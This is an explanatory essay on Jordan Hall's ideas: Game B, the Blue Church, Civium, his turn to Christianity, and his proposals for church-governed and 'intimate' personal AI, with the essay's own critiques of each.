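The plainest objection to Game B is that a group that hoped to redesign civilization could not govern about a hundred people. Rutt conceded this to Denizen, calling it "quite ironic". He said the group "never even had a conversation on governance" and supposed they had expected governance to emerge by itself. He said he and others had spent much of their time since then thinking about it. Stefanotti suggested that dispersing may have been the right way to govern such a complex project, and Rutt agreed. That seems too generous, because Rutt had called off the meetings when he could no longer reconcile the factions.

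The failure is also a problem for Hall's theory, because a hundred people is well below the Dunbar number. He could reply that they were not a band, since they lived far apart, mostly talked online, and had not grown up together. But the strangers who moved to his town would not be a band either, at least for the first generation.

### The revival and the San Diego version

Weinstein brought Game B to a large audience when he appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2017. Rutt had set up a Facebook group in 2014 for the original members, who posted about once a month. People who searched for the term after the podcast found that group, and it grew to several thousand members, with 18 or 20 subgroups on subjects such as parenting and education.

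Hall had almost nothing to do with this. In the second interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he said he had spoken directly with almost none of the people discussing Game B on Twitter, and was delighted that they were working together without anyone in charge. He was more critical when he spoke to Denizen, complaining that people with a talent for marketing had turned the idea into "pop music to some extent".

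After the Staunton group broke up, Hall developed the theory in San Diego with Daniel Schmachtenberger, his Neurohacker co-founder, and the philosopher Forrest Landry. By Hall's account, the three had reached much the same conclusions separately but needed a long time to build a common language. Schmachtenberger came from the "integral" movement around the philosopher Ken Wilber, while Landry had his own system. In 2018 Hall and Schmachtenberger launched the Emergence Project, which later became the Consilience Project.

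Rutt and Weinstein called this branch the "San Diego interpretation of Game B", and it gave more weight to personal development than Rutt had. Hall wanted to restore people to the abilities he believes were common before farming, and he was wary of trying to turn them into superhumans. He told Rutt in 2019 that people were working at perhaps a tenth of normal human capacity. He gave no measurement for this figure, and it depends on the same uncertain claims about prehistory as the rest of his theory.

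Rutt preferred practice to theory. He wanted to start "Proto-B" communities of about 150 to 1,500 people, each trying different rules, such as how equally to share wealth. Unlike most eco-villages, they would trade with each other from the start and make it easy for members to move between them. Hall contributed a related concept called Civium, but he worried that such communities would care more about looking good in a brochure than about doing the hard underlying work. He thought people could learn more, and sooner, by becoming better parents and behaving decently online.

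Rutt died on May 27, 2026 (Rowson (2026)). He had been working on a book about Game B until the end, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. A book might have helped the movement, because even sympathetic people struggled to say what Game B was. Laurenson often found its members' conversations "so abstract that it drove me up the wall". A friend who commented on the writer Jonathan Rowson's tribute to Rutt remembered guests at a roast of Rutt asking what Game B was. The friend had seen some of Rutt's last essays on it, thought they finally made it clear, and hoped his family would publish them.

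Rutt had also given small grants to people in and around the movement, so when he died it lost a patron as well as its main organiser. Game B consists mostly of a wiki and scattered online groups, with no central body that could appoint a successor. Hall is unlikely to take over, because he told Denizen that he had "essentially no connection" with the online movement, and he has since turned to Christianity.

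## What has he argued as a writer and podcast guest, and what does he say about AI?

Hall has argued for about a decade that people are losing the ability to think and decide together. His remedy has changed from new ways of cooperating online to small towns and then to the church. In 2017, still writing as Greenhall, he published essays on Medium about how the internet was breaking broadcast media's hold on American politics. He then developed Civium, a theory of how people could leave big cities without losing what cities offer. By early 2024 he was a Christian, and in 2025 he proposed "intimate AI", which would serve one person and follow that person's considered values. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of an owner with bad values, and Hall probably underrates the companies with the most computing power.

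### The Blue Church

In "Understanding the Blue Church", Greenhall argued that mass media had given twentieth-century America a way to agree on things. Americans had moved from farms to factories and cities within a few generations, and he thought such a complex society needed something to hold it together. According to FEE's *How the Centralized Media Lost Its Power over the People* (2018), an excerpt from a book by Max Borders, he believed this system had evolved without a designer and become closely tied to the Democratic establishment.

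He explained the mechanism in a video for Big Think. When three networks dominated television, he said, three news anchors spoke to the whole country and nobody could answer back. A lecture to 500 students works the same way, so young people grow up used to receiving information. Experts in universities and think tanks settle a question, broadcasters pass on the answer, and the public accepts it. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Jordan Greenhall on media and society*, quoted a passage about the social pressure behind this. People who express the approved opinions belong to the tribe, and failing to express them "can be ruinous".

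The internet upset the arrangement because almost anyone can reply. Greenhall's example was a protest-themed Pepsi advertisement. Pepsi made it as if people would simply absorb the message, but viewers harshly criticized it online.

"Situational Assessment 2017" extended the argument to Donald Trump's election. According to FEE, Greenhall thought the established media had backed Hillary Clinton and lost to a digital insurgency. In his view, her opponents had stirred up a populist movement, which he called the "Red Religion", that combined old ideas with sophisticated online tools.

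This is a reasonable explanation of why so many professionals misjudged 2016, but it explains the decades before less well. Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan both won landslides while the three networks dominated, so any control the networks had on the Democrats' behalf was loose. One of Kling's readers pointed out that broadcasting can also serve the right, citing the television host Sean Hannity and the anchors at Sinclair's stations who read out a pro-Trump statement. Another reader liked the essay but thought it lacked data and examples.

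### Simulated thinking

In 2019 Hall took his point about education further on The Jim Rutt Show. He said the mind has a habit mode, which runs well-learned routines with little effort, and a seeking mode, which stays open to faint or unexpected signals. An experienced driver can hold a conversation because habit handles most of the driving, while a hunter tracking an animal has to stay alert to everything. People need both modes, and habit is better for doing the accounts.

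Hall used the term "simulated thinking" to describe habit that has taken over so completely that people mistake it for thought. He said that children discover by about third or fourth grade that school rewards them for repeating correct answers quickly, whether or not they understand them. As adults, they have a stock response to almost anything. These responses work well in familiar situations but badly in new ones, and he thinks the breakdown of Game A is a very new situation.

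Rutt gave the example of Hechinger, a home-improvement chain around Washington, D.C., with about 120 stores. He said it had watched Home Depot spread for 20 years, yet went bankrupt within a year of Home Depot's arrival. Rutt inferred from the bankruptcy that Hechinger's managers had only simulated thinking, but they may have thought hard and still been unable to match a bigger rival. Hall offered no way to spot simulated thinking before it fails, so it is easy to accuse anyone who loses or disagrees of doing it.

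### Civium

In "From City to Civium", another Medium essay, Hall asked why people crowd into cities and whether they still need to. His argument starts from research by Geoffrey West, Luis Bettencourt and others on how animals and cities change with size. He went through the argument with Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show in early 2024.

An animal's energy use grows with its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal twice as heavy uses only about 1.7 times as much energy. By contrast, a city's wealth and inventions grow with its population to the power of about 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11 percent more per person. If the rule held across the whole range, a city of eight million would produce about 2.8 times as much per person as a town of 8,000. Crime and sickness also grow faster than population.

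Hall guesses that cities are more productive because they connect minds. He compared them to networks under Metcalfe's law, which says that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its number of users, because *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. By that law, doubling a city's population would roughly quadruple its output, but output actually grows by a factor of 2.2. Most possible connections must therefore go unused. Hall partly acknowledged this when he said that a network's value depends on the conversations people actually have, and he called the comparison a conjecture he couldn't prove.

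He described three ways of bringing more minds together: building more densely, traveling faster, and sending messages instead of going in person. Each time cities grew, they had to invent institutions to cope with the side effects. London needed a professional police force and a sewer system, which he priced at about $50 billion in modern money.

Hall expects digital communication to become good enough that people can have the benefits of a huge city without living in one. They could then settle in communities of about 150 people, roughly the Dunbar number, and work with anyone in the world. Social media would also have to change. Companies now design it to sell attention, but in Civium it would have to lead people to their most worthwhile conversations.

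He thought the tipping point might have come in 2020 and that, if it hadn't, it was close. After it, he said, cities would be like an unplugged light bulb that stays warm for a while. That makes the theory hard to test, since cities could stay crowded for decades without contradicting it. People who no longer need to live near an office might also just move to a bigger house in the suburbs. Nothing in the scaling research suggests that they would form close communities of 150.

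### How Christianity changed his argument

Hall visited and lived in several places while looking for a site for Civium, then gave up. He had assumed that people could choose a value and live by it, as he did when he became a vegetarian at 20 and remained one for 20 years, but he found that most people need institutions that make this easy. The city people he met had little in common beyond being pleasant to each other, which is not enough when somebody dies and leaves a family to support. He also concluded that a new culture takes generations to build. Puritan settlers could found towns quickly because they copied a complete way of life that had taken about six generations to work out.

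He had meanwhile been working with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke on the idea behind an earlier episode of The Jim Rutt Show, titled "The Religion That Is Not a Religion." They wanted to keep the parts of religion that bind people together, such as shared rituals and an agreed order of values, and remove the parts that corrupt it. Vervaeke rejected the supernatural, but Hall was less sure. Hall also came to think that nobody could design a working religion in the time available, and that it would be better to revive an existing tradition, which he compared to watering a wilted plant.

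He then began attending a church, where the health and liveliness of the young people impressed him. He thought it would be wrong to take part while privately reinterpreting the members' beliefs, he told The Jim Rutt Show, so he spent about six months reading theology and working through his objections. He was baptized, and describes himself as a committed Christian who believes in a personal God. He calls faith "a faculty for navigating a particular relationship with reality" and says it improves with practice.

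Hall also said he had satisfied himself that the Trinity is logically necessary in any possible universe, but he didn't give the proof on the show. Rutt, an agnostic, doubted Hall's conclusions but not his sincerity. When Rutt read out a church statement about bringing society under Christian principles and said it sounded like theocracy, Hall called theocracy the "satanic version" of the idea. He believes nobody can bring another person to the good by force.

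Through his new faith, he found a working example of what he had been trying to design. He described his church, which had about 150 members, as a fairly mature version of Rutt's Proto-B communities. But he didn't know how it could grow much further without losing its closeness, which was an old problem for Game B too.

### Should a church govern AI?

Hall applied all this to AI in an episode of The Jim Rutt Show released on February 13, 2025 (*Transcript of EP 284*). He starts by rejecting the usual choice between letting the state govern AI and leaving it to the market, and prefers a third way, the commons, in which a community looks after what it shares. He considers the commons older and more basic than the state or the market, and thinks medieval common land was a remnant of it.

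By "church" he means the practices that make a group of people into a community. He applies the word beyond Christianity, saying that the Athenians who worshipped Athena had a church in this sense. Without such a community to restrain them, he argued, markets become a pursuit of money for its own sake and states get drawn into races they cannot risk losing. He gave the example of people who wanted the United States to invest $500 billion in AI because otherwise China would win.

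He thinks AI is more dangerous than most other technologies because people can use it to make better AI. Programmers who work three times as fast with AI can build tools that make them ten times as fast, so the process doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself. Their competitors then have to buy those tools to survive, and the payments fund the next version. He argues that power therefore gathers around the few people who run the leading companies. Rutt compared the result to feudalism, but Hall expected something worse, because a medieval king at least acknowledged duties to God, while these leaders would discard people who were no longer useful to them.

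Communities can govern shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. But those users could usually see who was taking too much and punish them. A church has no such power over an AI company on another continent, and Hall didn't say what rules it would make or how it would enforce them. His most practical suggestion was that talented engineers, including those who had joined OpenAI hoping to do good, could leave and organise around better values. That would hurt the companies only if few others were willing to replace them.

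### Why he thinks AI can't be aligned with humanity

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what people intend. Hall holds that an AI can only be aligned with something that has a soul. In his view, a person has a soul and a real community can have one, but humanity is an abstraction and has none. By his definition, then, nobody can align AI with humanity.

Rutt objected that Aristotle thought of the soul as a thing's organising principle, and that societies have organising principles too. Hall answered that only a community has one. He described a society as a collection of people held together by procedures, and said it isn't even aligned with itself.

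Rutt then asked about a secular commune that answers to nobody but its members. Hall said such groups either are slowly falling apart or worship something without admitting it, such as money, reason or a guru. Rutt proposed a short written agreement, which members could revise as they learned, to increase human well-being within ecological limits. Hall said this was a religion too.

This argument works only if he stretches the meaning of "religion." If a revisable agreement among agnostics is a religion, then many charities and professional bodies are churches, and the claim that a church should govern AI becomes much less distinctive.

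A better argument for his conclusion doesn't depend on souls. Suppose three people rank three policies. Ann prefers A to B to C, Ben prefers B to C to A, and Cat prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives the group no consistent ranking, even though each person has one. An AI told to follow "what humanity wants" could face the same problem.

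But this rules out only one kind of alignment, since an AI could still follow rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as not helping with murder. Individuals also contradict themselves, which is why Hall wants them to sort out their values first.

### Intimate AI

Hall's alternative is to align each AI with one person. He described a plan with roughly these parts:

1. The owner keeps the hardware at home, and it is biometrically locked to them.
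2. The AI learns from the owner's life and relationships, which gives it data that no company can buy.
3. It acts as a "wisdom coach", helping the owner work out what they value and notice when they don't live by it.
4. It screens calls, messages and scams, so that outsiders reach the AI before they reach the person.
5. Owners with clear values connect their AIs and work together.

Rutt liked the screening, which he and Hall had discussed in 2013, and called it a trillion-dollar opportunity. For the coaching, he suggested "value cards", a method Joe Edelman and colleagues had developed to help people discover what they care about. He was less keen on an AI for just one person, and wanted it to belong from the start to a network of people and AIs he trusted. Hall replied that a network can't be ethical until the people in it are, and that ethical people will naturally cooperate.

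Hall expected people to pay for an intimate AI because it would serve them better than a general one, even at writing software. That seems doubtful. Knowing someone's friendships and habits should help an AI draft their letters, but it won't help much in fixing their code. A company's AI could also learn the same things from any customer willing to share them. Hall's better selling point is control, since people who keep the machine at home have less reason to fear that it will be used against their interests.

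Rutt also asked whether intimate AI could arrive before a few companies took over. Hall said he had been working on the idea with a team, and that somebody could have a product in use within 12 months. That period ended in February 2026, and he does not appear to have released one. He thought it was a spiritual question whether people would choose intimate AI.

### Bad owners and big companies

Neither man asked what happens if the owner has bad values. The coaching doesn't solve this, because a person can be perfectly consistent and still cruel. A committed fanatic may be more consistent than most people. If the AI helps the fanatic, it is dangerous, and if it refuses, it is following a standard other than its owner's values.

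Hall could answer that the church is the safeguard. He told Rutt that members of his own church point out when he fails to live by what he professes, and that he trusts them enough to change. But this only works for people who want correction, and he believes nobody may force it on the rest. Other people's AIs might block a fanatic's scams and propaganda, but they would be little help against someone who used AI to make a biological weapon.

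Hall said that discovering something new in AI takes a great deal of computing power, but that others can soon copy the result for a thousandth of the cost or less. Friends of his were running R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on their own computers. This is good evidence that people can run capable AI without a big company's permission.

It is weaker evidence that home systems can keep up, and Hall's remedy conflicts with his warning on this point. Suppose home systems stay six months behind the best ones. If the best systems double in ability every year, they are about 1.4 times as capable as the home systems. If progress speeds up to tenfold a year, as it might with the feedback loop he describes, they are more than three times as capable. A company can also run a million copies of its AI at once, while a household may be able to run only one. Intimate AI could still protect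 people's privacy and independence, but it would not necessarily stop power from concentrating.

### The Great Transition

Hall's tone became more urgent in 2026. On March 3 he appeared on an "emergency" episode of a theology podcast, *The AI Apocalypse is Here*, to discuss AI agents and the jobs they might replace. He also wrote three Substack essays on what he calls the Great Transition. Readers debated them in a Second Renaissance forum thread, *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*.

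According to a critical reader there, Hall predicts that AI will divide people into highly capable "superpowered nodes" and a majority who drift into comfortable decline. He argues that large organisations grew because coordinating people was expensive, and that AI makes it cheap enough for small local businesses to compete again. He wants churches to anchor the resulting "Divine Economy", in which people organise their work around a vocation. He writes that only *pistis* (Greek for "faith") allows large-scale cooperation without central control. If he is right, faith would solve the problem he and Rutt left open in Game B.

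The reader found the economics plausible but saw no reason why easier coordination should lead to churches rather than cooperatives or better public services. The reader also worried that the plan leaves out people who are ill, caring for others or not religious. Another participant replied that every institution has insiders and outsiders, and that Hall is entitled to promote his own vision. That reply is fair but incomplete, because Hall also expects the system that everyone else depends on to fail.

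In a forecast that is easier to check, Hall wrote that companies selling software by subscription were finished because AI agents would soon build whatever people needed. A forum member who studies the industry disagreed, because large customers also pay for security, record-keeping and software that works the same way for everyone.

In the third essay, by the critical reader's account, Hall wants churches to use religious freedom law to offer members experimental, personalised treatments outside normal medical regulation. He has a point that regulators designed their rules for mass-produced drugs, and that these rules are a poor fit for a treatment made for one patient. But under the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act, the government can enforce a rule that burdens religion if it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. Protecting patients from untested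 drugs would probably count as a compelling reason. Patients in Hall's sanctuaries would also have less protection if a treatment harmed them.
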